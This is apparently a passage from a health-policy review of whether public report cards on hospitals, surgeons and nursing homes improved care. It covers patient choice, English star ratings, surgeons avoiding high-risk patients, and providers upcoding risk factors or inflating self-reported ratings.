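The scores varied most in maternity care, where hospitals blamed heavy bleeding after delivery for much of their poor performance. The table covers hospitals whose maternity scores were worse than expected at the start. The follow-up results come from *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005).

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
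|---|---|---|---|
| Working to reduce bleeding after delivery, at nine months | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Maternity score still worse than expected, after two years | 1 of 8 hospitals | about two thirds of 15 | almost two thirds of 12 |

Hospitals that received private reports had the same information about their own maternity care as hospitals whose scores were published, but they were much less likely to act on it. Managers of the publicly scored hospitals disliked the report more and trusted its data less. Those whose hospitals scored poorly expected the report to damage the hospital's public image, but not its market share.

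They were right about market share. Hibbard and colleagues found no shift towards better hospitals in the year after publication, and only 4% of people who had come across the report said soon afterwards that they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Many more talked about it. Local people also remembered who had done badly: 63% of those who had come across the report could name a poorly rated hospital soon after publication, compared with 40% of people surveyed before it. Two years later the figure was down to 46%, so the stain on a hospital's name had mostly faded. (Wisconsin is a hard place to test patient choice, because most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, and changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors.)

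This is the best evidence for the reputation route, but it rests on eight hospitals that were not randomly assigned. They were in the public report because they were in the Alliance's area, and earlier dealings with the Alliance may have made them readier to respond. When Hibbard and colleagues compared changes in maternity scores across all the hospitals and adjusted for size, hospitals in the public report did no better than those given private reports, and both groups did better than those given none. The advantage of publication is fragile, because it reappeared only when they left out one large hospital in the public group whose score had got worse.

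The survey answers need some caution too. In Ontario's randomised trial, hospitals with published scores were also more likely to say they had started to improve, yet their measured care was hardly better than at other hospitals. In Wisconsin, the answers were more consistent with the scores. Hospitals whose scores improved had reported an average of 5.7 of seven possible kinds of maternity improvement work, compared with 2.6 at hospitals whose scores did not change.

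### England's star ratings and Wales

England's National Health Service put the strongest pressure on hospitals' reputations. From 2001, it gave hospitals public star ratings based largely on waiting times. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, and well-rated hospitals got more freedom from central control. Wales also had waiting-time targets, but it did not publish a ranking or punish hospitals that missed them.

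In *Naming and shaming* (2009), Besley, Bevan and Burchardi treated the difference between England and Wales as a natural experiment, since the two countries had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001. By 2002, waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to the London School of Economics, where Bevan continued this research. A later review estimated that the English policy reduced the number of patients waiting between nine and twelve months by 67%.

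That is far larger than any effect of a report card on death rates, partly because waiting times are easier to control. A hospital can see exactly who has waited too long and treat those patients next, but a surgeon has no such direct way to reduce deaths. England also kept tightening the target. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from a British health economics institute, lists a maximum wait of 18 months in 2000, 12 months in 2003 and 6 months in 2005.

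England and Wales differed in more than star ratings. The Health Foundation's *Has devolution improved NHS performance?* (2014) notes that England promoted competition between hospitals while Wales rejected it, and that Wales merged the purchasing and provision of care, which England kept separate. A comparison of England with Scotland, by Carol Propper and co-authors, also found that the English policy shortened waits. But Scotland had made the same choices as Wales on competition and purchasing, so this comparison cannot rule out those differences as the cause of England's shorter waits.

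Even if England's performance regime caused the whole effect, publicity may not have been the reason. England introduced the ratings, the targets and the threat of dismissal together, and a manager who might be sacked for long waits has reason to shorten them whether or not newspapers print the figures.

### Weighing the three routes

*Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021), the source of the 67% figure, reviews 45 studies from 2000 to 2020. It reports positive effects in 5 of 10 studies of selection and in 15 of 21 studies of efforts to improve care. At first sight, this is clearly stronger evidence for the providers' own response than for patient choice.

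The counts are a rough guide. Two of the ten selection studies were about whether surgeons avoided risky patients. Of the eight on choice of provider, five were positive. One of those five concerns insurers, which were less likely to sign contracts with surgeons who had high death rates. For another, by Mukamel and colleagues, the review gives an effect of 7% to 8%, but that is the effect of quality that patients could already infer, and it barely changed with publication. The effect of the newly published information was about 6%.

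Randomised trials have found mixed effects on the choice of hospital. Dutch family doctors who received report cards sent more breast cancer patients to better-scoring hospitals, but did not change their referrals for cataract surgery or for hip and knee replacements. In an American trial, information about hospitals' caesarean rates made no difference, as 6.8% of the women who received it chose a hospital with a low rate, compared with 7.0% of those who did not.

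The count of 15 out of 21 probably overstates the evidence that providers respond. Three of the positive studies appear to come from a single trial of prescribing in China, and one of those three found fewer prescriptions for combinations of antibiotics but more for antibiotics overall and for injections. Prang and colleagues also did not separate reputation from the other reasons a provider might have to improve. Their review supports the view that providers respond more readily than patients do, but it cannot show why.

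### What made a score matter

Hibbard and colleagues think Wisconsin's report worked because people saw it and could tell at once which hospitals had done badly. The Alliance put it in the Madison newspaper, employers sent it to workers' homes, and its table ranked the hospitals from best to worst, with a band of colour across the top group. New York's experience also suggests that a clear label for poor performance matters more than praise. Hospitals flagged for high mortality lost patients and improved, while those flagged for low mortality changed little in patient numbers or performance. In Ontario's trial, wide publicity alone did much less.

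Repeated publication probably matters too, though there is less evidence for it. Hospitals in Wisconsin expected another public report in two years, and three quarters of those with poor maternity scores expected to do better in it. The Alliance never published one. The expectation may have been enough to get hospitals to start improving, but a publisher that doesn't follow through can't rely on it again. England kept its hospitals under pressure by later setting stricter targets.

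Providers responded most clearly to published scores in places where someone also had power over them. English managers could lose their jobs, and New York's hospitals needed the state's permission to do heart surgery. The Alliance published scores but also bought care from every hospital in its area. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown, but a score seems to matter most when a provider has to answer for it to someone other than the patient. The same pressure gives providers more reason to fake improvement, and colleagues of Bevan's at England's health inspectorate suspected that hospitals and ambulance services were already gaming their ratings.

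## Did doctors turn away the sickest patients?

A surgeon whose death rate is published can lower it by refusing the patients most likely to die. Risk adjustment reduces the incentive to do this, because a very sick patient adds to a hospital's expected deaths as well as to its actual ones. Some incentive remains because surgeons know things about their patients that no model includes, and because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a score based on a few hundred operations.

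### How refusing patients improves an adjusted score

In the earlier example, a hospital does 200 bypass operations a year and has 6 deaths where the model predicted 5. Suppose that ten of its patients are frail and each has a 20% chance of dying, but the registry's form has no box for frailty, so the model puts each one's risk at only 10%, based on age and recorded illnesses. On average two of the ten will die, while the model predicts one death.

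If the surgeons refuse all ten frail patients and treat the other 190 exactly as before, deaths fall from 6 to 4 and expected deaths from 5 to 4. The adjusted rate drops from 3.0% to 2.5%, the state average. Nobody has received better care, and the score doesn't include what happens to the ten who were refused.

The gain comes from the model's error. If the ten had actually had a 10% risk, refusing them would have removed one observed death and one expected death, and the adjusted rate would have risen slightly, to 3.1%. On average, then, surgeons gain little by refusing patients whose illnesses the model captures well, but they do gain by refusing those who are sicker than their records suggest, whom they can often identify. As Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?*, a record may correctly show that a patient has diabetes or heart failure without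 showing how severe it is.

Even if the risk model were perfect, a cautious surgeon would have a reason to refuse the sickest patients, because their results vary more by chance. Among ten patients with a correctly modelled risk of 20%, the chance of at least two more deaths than expected is about one in eight. Among ten patients with a risk of 2%, it is about one in a thousand. Good luck with sick patients can also improve a surgeon's score, but surgeons may fear a low ranking more than they value a high one, and patients' reaction to New York's flags gave them some reason to.

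Weaker surgeons have another reason to turn away the sickest patients. Most surgeons can get a fairly healthy patient through a bypass, so differences in skill probably show mainly in the hard cases. A weak surgeon who takes only easy cases will look much like a good one. This could even help patients, if better surgeons treat the ones turned away.

### What doctors told researchers

Many heart specialists say that report cards made them or their colleagues more cautious. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania after the state began publishing bypass results. Of the surgeons, 63% said they had become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In New York, 67% of heart surgeons had refused, in the preceding year, at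 least one patient they considered high-risk. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes all three figures from a 2005 article by Rachel Werner and David Asch.

The New York figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many surgeons would have said the same before 1990. Surgeons have always turned down some patients who were too ill to survive an operation. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes a later survey that asked about motive. Almost two thirds of responding cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts admitted avoiding PCI, the artery-opening procedure, at least twice because a bad result might hurt their published record.

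A doctor's admission about their own behaviour is more persuasive than a complaint about colleagues, but it doesn't show how many patients were affected. Doctors who resent being graded also have a reason to tell researchers that the grades do harm.

### Following every heart attack patient

Records of bypass operations leave out the patients surgeons refused, so Dranove and colleagues started with heart attack patients. Surgeons don't control who has a heart attack, and patients who survive the first hours generally end up in hospital, almost always the one they first reached. If report cards lead surgeons to avoid sick patients, any harm should appear among heart attack patients as a group, including those who never had an operation.

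The study used Medicare records of about 1.77 million elderly Americans who entered hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994. By 1994, about 16% of such patients had a bypass within a year. New York and Pennsylvania were the only states that required bypass report cards based on detailed clinical records. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places with a policy to the change in places without it. Anything that altered heart care equally across the country, such as a new drug, cancels out.

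The total cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year measures how sick the patient already was. The averages below are in 1995 dollars.

| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
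| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients changed about equally in states with and without report cards. But the amount of hospital care that bypass patients had needed before surgery fell in the two states with report cards relative to the others, by roughly 4% to 5% in estimates that use every year and adjust for the type of hospital. This contradicts New York's own registry, in which bypass patients appeared to be getting sicker. The discrepancy may arise because surgeons fill in the registry's form and could overstate how sick their patients are, but they cannot change the previous year's hospital bills.

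Dranove and colleagues then separated the heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, about 29%, from the healthier majority. The next table shows the estimated effect of the report cards per 100 patients. Where it gives two figures, the first assumes that the effect began in New York in 1991, after the state published hospitals' results, and the second assumes that it began in 1993, after surgeons' names became public.

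| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 or +1.4 | +0.2 or −0.1 |
| PCI | −1.7 or −1.0 | −1.5 or −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.4 or +0.1 | +0.4 or +0.8 |

The extra bypass operations went entirely to the healthier patients, who had a small reduction in heart failure. Among the sicker patients, bypasses did not increase, PCIs fell, and readmissions for heart failure rose noticeably. In 1994, 9.4% of all heart attack patients were readmitted with heart failure. Treatment also slowed. A catheter examination of the arteries is usually the first step towards either procedure, and the share of all patients who had one within a day of arriving fell by about three or four percentage points relative to other states.

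The evidence that more patients died is weaker. Deaths within a year rose by 0.45 percentage points across all heart attack patients, on a base of 33%, but this rise is only marginally significant. The rise of 0.8 points among the sicker patients is statistically significant with the 1993 starting date, but with the earlier date it is about half as large and could easily be due to chance.

One encouraging result was that heart attack patients within the same hospital became more alike in how sick they were, and teaching hospitals in the two states took on a sicker group. Bypass patients' previous hospital costs fell only at the other hospitals, by about 17%. Presumably some patients whom those hospitals refused found a surgeon at a teaching hospital, which is the better matching that supporters of report cards hoped for. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more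 harm than good in their first years, because spending per patient rose by about 4% and the sicker patients did worse.

The harm looks rather large for the change in treatment. For every 100 sicker patients, doctors did one or two fewer procedures, yet there were two more returns with heart failure. The researchers suggest that delays and a general caution about invasive treatment might explain the rest of the harm. When they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the harm was more in proportion to the change in treatment, with about three fewer procedures and 1.5 more returns with heart failure. But only two states had report cards, so anything else that went wrong for sick patients there after 1991 would look like an effect of publication. The researchers allowed for a separate steady trend in the two states and still found the harm, which makes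 a slow drift an unlikely cause but does not rule out a sudden change.

### Why the operations seemed to get safer

Dranove and colleagues also used the same Medicare records to look only at patients who had bypass surgery. The share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point in the two states relative to the rest of the country. Peterson and colleagues had found a similar improvement in New York.

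The example hospital shows how both results can be true. After it refuses the ten frail patients, its raw death rate falls from 3.0% (6 of 200) to 2.1% (4 of 190). Suppose three of the ten die without surgery, when two would have died with it. Deaths among the original 200 people then rise from 6 to 7, even though every table of bypass results shows an improvement.

Dranove and colleagues believe that this shift, rather than better surgery, explains the fall in deaths in New York and Pennsylvania, but they do not calculate whether it was large enough. Deaths fell nearly as much among bypass patients with no hospital stay in the previous year as among those with one, so a shift towards patients without a recent stay cannot explain much of the fall. For patient selection to explain the rest, surgeons would have had to choose patients using details that insurance claims do not record. That is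 plausible, because surgeons can improve their scores by avoiding patients whose risks go unrecorded, but better surgery would produce the same figures. This uncertainty is another reason to treat New York's 17% advantage over the national trend as an upper limit.

The verdict also covers only the short run. The data end in 1994, at most four years after the first report card, when mostly the same surgeons were still operating. Over time, weak surgeons may stop doing bypasses, as many of New York's worst-scoring surgeons later did, and others may improve. Those gains could outweigh the early harm, but the study stopped too early to show them.

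### Artery-opening procedures

If report cards discourage doctors from taking risky cases, the effect should be strong in percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), where doctors must decide quickly about patients who may die whatever they do. In *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (2005), Mauro Moscucci and colleagues compared 69,048 patients at 34 hospitals in New York, which published PCI results, with 11,374 at eight hospitals in Michigan, which did not. Patients in cardiogenic shock made up 2.56% of the Michigan group and 0.38% of the New York group, a nearly sevenfold difference. Heart attacks accounted for 14.4% of procedures in Michigan and 8.7% in New York.

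This explains why New York had a much lower raw death rate, but the difference disappeared after risk adjustment. Its doctors were doing lower-risk procedures, and there was no sign that they did them more safely. If patients in shock died as often as McAllister and colleagues found in England and Wales, the difference in the share of patients in shock would alone account for about 0.6 of the 0.7 percentage point gap in raw death rates between the two states.

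Fear of a bad score is one possible reason. But Moscucci and colleagues had no figures from before New York began publishing scores, and they studied only patients who had the procedure. The two states may always have treated or recorded shock differently.

Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, partly addressed this problem by starting with everyone who had a heart attack, as Dranove and colleagues did. They compared Medicare patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with those in seven nearby states that did not publish PCI results. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had PCI, compared with 42.7% in the others. The rates were 61.8% and 68.0% for patients with the type of heart attack that needs the fastest treatment, and 41.5% and 46.7% for those in shock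 or cardiac arrest. There was no such gap for patients with the less urgent type of heart attack, according to MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes*.

Massachusetts began reporting during the study, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The raw share of heart attack patients who got PCI there barely changed, from 40.6% before reporting to 41.1% afterwards, although news reports said it had declined. In the comparison states, the share rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. The difference was larger among patients with shock or cardiac arrest. Before reporting, Massachusetts gave PCI to 44.2% of these patients, against 36.6% in the comparison states. Afterwards, its share was 43.9%, while theirs had risen to 44.8%. If reporting was the cause, it kept Massachusetts doctors from joining a general move towards treating sicker patients.

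*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) examined the use of pumps and other devices that support a failing heart, covering 13,043 hospital stays for shock from 2005 to 2011. Among matched patients, 32.2% received such a device in New York and Massachusetts, against 36.4% in five nearby states without reporting. The study's main result is that the odds of receiving one were half as high in the reporting states, which implies a much bigger gap than these percentages show, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Patients in the reporting states were also more likely to die in hospital, but not if their shock followed a heart attack. A report card on PCI should matter most for heart attack patients, so other differences between the states may explain the extra deaths.

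### Were the missing procedures futile?

Skipping a procedure does no harm if it would not have helped the patient. Some patients in shock or cardiac arrest will die whatever doctors do, and skipping the procedure spares them an invasive treatment. Joynt and colleagues suggested that doctors in their study might have been avoiding futile procedures or might have feared a poor rating, and said they could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

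The main evidence for futility is that overall deaths did not differ significantly. Within 30 days, 12.8% of heart attack patients had died in the reporting states and 12.1% in the others. This is weak evidence because treatment rates differed by only five patients in every hundred. Even if one in ten of those patients had died for lack of a procedure, the death rate would have risen by only half a percentage point, less than the 0.7-point gap between the two groups of states.

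Death rates for the most urgent type of heart attack were higher in the reporting states, at 13.5% against 11.0%, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Missing procedures can hardly explain the whole gap. For every hundred patients, about six fewer were treated and 2.5 more died, so two in every five of the missing procedures would have had to prevent a death. Patients or hospitals in the reporting states probably differed in some other way too.

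Some of the skipped procedures were probably futile, but New York's later experience makes it hard to believe that most were. Kelham and colleagues note that after the state stopped counting shock patients in its published results, more of these patients had PCI and fewer died in hospital.

### Black and Hispanic patients

Doctors who want to avoid risky patients have to guess who they are, and may rely on group traits such as race. In *Racial profiling* (2005), Rachel Werner and colleagues tested whether New York's bypass report card led doctors to do this. They compared how often white patients and black or Hispanic patients had bypass surgery after a heart attack, before and after the state's first report card, and adjusted for differences among patients and among hospitals.

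The gap in bypass surgery between white patients and black and Hispanic patients widened in New York immediately after the report card was published, but did not change significantly in the comparison states. New York's gaps in PCI and catheter examinations, which the bypass report card did not score, did not widen relative to those states. It is therefore unlikely that black and Hispanic patients' access to heart care had worsened in general. But the researchers did not observe what surgeons were thinking, so the study cannot show that surgeons used race as a sign of risk.

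The gap later shrank to about its earlier size. Surgeons may have learned that the risk model protected them better than they had feared, or other changes may have offset the effect. The change came too late for patients who had missed a useful operation in the first years.

Mukamel and colleagues studied how patients in the same state chose surgeons, and their findings were more hopeful. They suggested that report cards could help minority patients reach the best surgeons, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the work. The two findings are compatible because Werner and colleagues looked at who got an operation at all, while Mukamel and colleagues studied only people who had one.

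### Did patients have to leave New York?

If New York's surgeons were refusing sick patients, some of those patients should have gone to other states. In 1996 Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues reported that a larger share of high-risk bypass patients were leaving the state for surgery after publication began. Two years later, Peterson and colleagues found the opposite trend in Medicare records. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and elderly patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack.

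Peterson and colleagues' figures make a mass departure very unlikely, at least among older patients. But the figures include everyone who left, whatever their risk. The total could have fallen even if more very sick patients left, because there were few of them, so Omoigui and colleagues may also have been right. The rise in bypass surgery after heart attacks does not show that sick patients kept their access either, because Dranove and colleagues found the same rise and traced it to the healthier patients.

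Peterson and colleagues' data stop at the end of 1992, only a year after newspapers first printed surgeons' death rates. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, the researchers warned that surgeons might have changed their practice since then and that younger patients might have fared differently.

### England's bowel cancer surgeons

The clearest evidence against widespread avoidance comes from England. In June 2013 the National Health Service began publishing each surgeon's death rate after planned operations for bowel cancer. In a survey of 293 surgeons, almost all worried that colleagues might stop operating on high-risk patients. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) checked whether this happened in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*. They followed all 111,431 patients in the national audit who were diagnosed with bowel cancer between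 April 2011 and March 2015, including those who never had surgery.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery to remove the cancer | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

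Surgeons operated on the same share of patients as before, and those patients were about as sick. They did not send more patients to other hospitals or switch to less risky operations for rectal cancer. The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which was the only hint that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients. Similar falls occurred in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, so surgeons were probably following a wider change in practice.

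If surgeons had reduced deaths entirely by refusing patients with a 20% risk of dying, they would have had to refuse about 39 of every 1,000 people who would otherwise have had planned surgery. The share of all patients having major surgery would then have fallen by about two percentage points. That would be obvious in a study this large, unless surgeons had also operated on a similar number of healthier patients whom they would not have operated on before.

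Deaths after planned surgery also fell faster than the existing trend, while deaths after emergency surgery, which the scores did not cover, stayed level. This is one of the better results in favour of publication, but it comes from a before-and-after study of one country, and other changes in 2013, such as better preparation of patients, could have made planned surgery safer. The study tests what happened when individual surgeons' scores became public. English hospitals' death rates had been public since 2010, so any surgeons who responded to those figures by avoiding risky cases may have done so before the study began.

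A study of PCI in London supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. British cardiologists' individual results became public in 2012. Kelham and colleagues describe their group's analysis of more than 120,000 procedures from 2005 to 2015. Patients became older and sicker during that period, and more of them were in shock. Deaths within 30 days had been rising before publication and fell by 35% after it. The researchers saw no sign of avoidance, but they had records only of people who had the procedure. The growing share of very sick patients doesn't rule out avoidance either, because Massachusetts' neighbours also began treating more of them during those years. London's doctors might have taken on even more without the scores.

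Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure from published results because they do not compete for patients as American doctors do. They concede that this is uncertain because emergency patients rarely choose their doctor in either country. The type of operation may matter more. A surgeon who refuses a bypass can often offer drugs or PCI instead and defend that as reasonable medical judgement. For many patients with bowel cancer, removing the tumour is the best hope of a cure, so refusing to operate is much harder to justify to the patient or colleagues.

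## Did providers change the records instead of the care?

A hospital can improve its adjusted death rate by recording more illness in the patients it treats, without turning anyone away. The hospital's own staff fill in the forms used for risk adjustment, and each extra illness they record raises the hospital's expected number of deaths.

### How extra diagnoses lower the adjusted rate

In the earlier example, a hospital does 200 bypass operations and has 6 deaths where the model predicted 5. Suppose the staff record an extra illness for 40 patients, and each entry adds 2.5 percentage points to that patient's predicted risk. Expected deaths rise by 40 × 0.025, or 1, from 5 to 6. The observed-to-expected ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.0, so the adjusted rate falls from 3.0% to the state average of 2.5%. To earn the same score through better care, the surgeons would have had to save one of the six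 patients who died.

Upcoding on this scale would rarely save a hospital with terrible results from being marked as having high mortality. New York gives that mark to a hospital with 5 expected deaths if it has at least 11 actual deaths, and with 6 expected deaths the threshold rises only to 12. The extra diagnoses help a hospital in the middle of the table more, because newspapers may rank hospitals there on small differences.

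It is not unusual for an illness to add 2.5 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk of dying, which might take it from 2% to 4.5%. Some entries raise the predicted risk far more. One example of gaming in OHE (2004) is entering 115 as the age of patients whose details were missing. In the British model for artery-opening procedures (PCI), that age would multiply the predicted odds of death by about 35 compared with a patient of average age.

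Massachusetts has a special entry for PCI patients who arrive close to death, for instance in a coma or while staff are still trying to restart the heart. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that 69.8% of these patients died, compared with 4.5% of other patients who were in shock or had the most urgent type of heart attack. One such entry can therefore add more than half a death to a hospital's expected total. Experts reviewed 128 of these entries in 2009 and accepted only 91. The other 37 may have been honest mistakes, but two such mistakes would help a hospital more than the 40 extra illnesses in the example.

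*Risk-Adjusted Mortality* also describes how a hospital can use its own records to find the diagnoses that most often go with a higher risk category. The researchers tried this on two rating systems, and 18 of the top 25 diagnoses were the same in both. They suggest teaching doctors to "identify and document those conditions that increase risk of death", for the sake of the hospital's revenue and reputation. This is honest if the patients have the conditions, but a hospital that wanted to exaggerate its patients' risk would find the same list just as useful.

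Discharge records may not separate the illnesses a patient arrived with from those that began in hospital, so a hospital can even get credit for its own mistakes. If a patient's heart stops because of a surgical error and the hospital codes this like an existing illness, the error raises expected deaths as well as actual ones. *Dying to Know*, which reviewed American report cards for British policymakers, uses the term "death code creep" for the deliberate coding of more catastrophic events in dying patients.

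### The jump in New York's recorded risk factors

The best-known accusation of upcoding concerns New York's bypass programme. Green and Wintfeld (1995) compared how often hospitals recorded certain risk factors in 1989, the first year of data, and in 1991. Shahian and colleagues give these figures:

| Risk factor | Share of patients, 1989 | Share of patients, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
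| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain that is getting worse or comes on at rest) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

That is 29 more recorded risk factors for every 100 patients, compared with 20 per 100 in the example above. Kidney failure can hardly have become seven times as common in two years, so hospitals must have changed how they recorded it. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals might have been inflating their expected death counts.

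Chassin and colleagues, who had run the programme, disagreed. They attributed most of the jump to changes in the state's definitions of the risk factors. They also said that hospitals had under-recorded illness in 1989, that the state had found and corrected this, and that the figures then stabilised.

Recording real illness more fully looks the same as upcoding in a table like this one. If the 40 patients did have the extra illness and the staff had overlooked it, 2.5% is the fair rate and the original 3.0% was too high.

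The most direct way to tell the two apart is to check the forms against patients' medical records. New York did this, and Chassin and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between the expected death rates calculated from the hospitals' data and from the auditors' corrected data. This is good evidence against widespread cheating, but the state did one audit in 1989 and began annual audits only in 1992, so auditors may never have checked many of the forms from the years of the jump. The overall result could also hide bad data at a few hospitals, and *Dying to Know* notes that an audit did find suspect data at a small number of them. This kind of audit also wouldn't catch a doctor who exaggerated in the medical record itself.

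Another test is whether a recorded diagnosis still predicts death as well as it used to. Suppose patients with kidney failure have a 10% risk of dying and everyone else has a 2% risk. If hospitals record kidney failure for as many patients without the disease as with it, the average risk among patients with the diagnosis drops to 6%. A model refitted to the new data will give the diagnosis less weight. A falling weight is a warning sign of false diagnoses, although it could also mean that hospitals had begun to record milder but genuine cases.

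Because New York refits its model for each report, a hospital gains from upcoding only if it exaggerates more than the others. Upcoding by others also hurts honest hospitals. In the kidney example, a hospital that records only real cases gets credit for 0.06 expected deaths per case instead of 0.10. Once some hospitals exaggerate, the others are under pressure to do the same.

A third check is to use records that surgeons can't alter, such as the earlier hospital bills that Dranove and colleagues examined. Those bills suggest that much of the apparent rise in illness came from changes in recording, but they can't show whether the new entries were false or described real illnesses that had previously been left out.

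To judge whether care improved, how much the records changed matters more than whether hospitals were honest. The rise in recorded illness accounts for 57% of the fall in New York's adjusted death rate from 1989 to 1992. Changes in recording could explain at most that share if patients were as sick as before, and more if patients were becoming healthier, as the bills suggest.

However, changes in recording can't explain New York's lead over the rest of the country, because Peterson and colleagues compared falls in unadjusted rates. A surgeon can affect an unadjusted rate by choosing healthier patients, but not by recording more illnesses.

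The state is probably right about most of the jump, since a new registry with changing definitions would produce one even if nobody cheated. But some hospitals did cheat or make serious errors. Hannan and colleagues later found inflated risk factors, as well as patients who had died and were missing from their hospital's list.

### Recoding in England

English hospitals faced a similar suspicion over how they recorded palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering when a cure is unlikely. Doctors expect many of these patients to die, so a palliative code can make a death count for less in an adjusted score. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* describes a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British deaths recorded under palliative care, and treats it as an abuse of the data. The rise may have been abuse,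 but palliative care could also have become more common, or hospitals could have recorded it more carefully. As in New York, the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

More informative evidence comes from England, where a surveillance system sends an alert when deaths at a hospital trust look too high. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system with subsequent hospital mortality in England* found that most trusts appeared to change some of their data after alerts about heart attacks or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the changes reduced both observed and expected deaths, and the adjusted risk of death rose by 1% to 5%, the opposite of what trusts trying to hide bad results would have wanted.

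Death rates fell substantially about nine months after the alerts. The recoding could not have caused this fall, because its effect was small and in the wrong direction. The unadjusted rates fell more than the adjusted ones, which is the opposite of what upcoding would produce.

### Nursing homes that report their own scores

New York checked its hospitals' data, but the American government for years accepted much of its information about nursing homes without checking it. It gives each home between one and five stars. Brookings (2016) explains that the rating is based on inspections, staffing and a set of quality measures. Independent inspectors visit the homes, but the homes supplied their own staffing figures and quality measures.

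The inspection result sets the starting number of stars, and only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five. The self-reported parts can raise or lower that number, according to the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive. A home that did badly in its inspection therefore has a good reason to report high scores on the rest. The stars also affect business. Brookings cites a study by Rachel Werner and colleagues in which one-star homes' market share fell by 8% after the ratings came out and five-star homes' share rose by more than 6%.

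*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) looked for signs of inflated ratings at 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The researchers combined the ratings with the homes' financial data and with complaints to the state, which a home can't write itself. If self-reported scores are accurate, then among homes with the same inspection result, those with more stars overall should get fewer complaints.

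To estimate how many homes were inflating their ratings, Han and colleagues picked out a group that showed no sign of it and used that group to model the rating a home should get. They then predicted the highest plausible rating for each of the other homes (NIHCM, 2017), and classed a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher than that. Between 6% and 8.5% of the homes, or roughly 70 to 100, were likely inflators. Larger homes and for-profit homes were especially likely to be in this group, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*.

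These homes are suspects. Nobody compared their reports with their staff rotas or patients' charts, and a home that was unusually good in ways the model didn't cover would look like a cheat. On the other hand, the method misses any home that exaggerated but stayed below its highest plausible rating. The true share could be well above 8.5% or somewhat below 6%. (The government later replaced the homes' own staffing figures with payroll data.)

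Some nursing homes also improved their scores by diagnosing residents with schizophrenia. One published measure is the share of long-term residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes have often used to quieten people with dementia. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia because the drugs are a standard treatment for it, so a resident on the drugs who is given that diagnosis no longer counts against the home.

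Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, a rate of 20%. If a doctor diagnoses 10 of the 20 with schizophrenia, those 10 are excluded from both numbers, and the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, although the same 20 people still take the drugs. A false diagnosis can also stay on a resident's record when they see other doctors, and it removes the pressure on the home to ask whether the drug is needed.

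### Cases that drop out of the count

Hospitals can also lower their adjusted rate by leaving patients out of the denominator. Suppose the example hospital omits one of its six deaths, a patient with a predicted risk of 10%. Observed deaths fall to 5 and expected deaths to 4.9, so the adjusted rate drops from 3.0% to about 2.6%. Omitting this one patient lowers the rate almost as much as adding 40 diagnoses, which is why New York compares each hospital's list with the state's separate discharge database.

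A subtler method is to move the patient into a category that isn't published. Normand and Shahian described in 2007 how a surgeon could do this when a report card covers only bypass operations done on their own. If the surgeon expected a bad result, they could add a minor step, such as closing a small hole between the heart's upper chambers. The operation would then count as "bypass plus other" and be left out of the published figures. Massachusetts prevented this for that repair by still counting the combined operation as an ordinary bypass. Normand and Shahian present the method as a risk and don't report how many surgeons used it.

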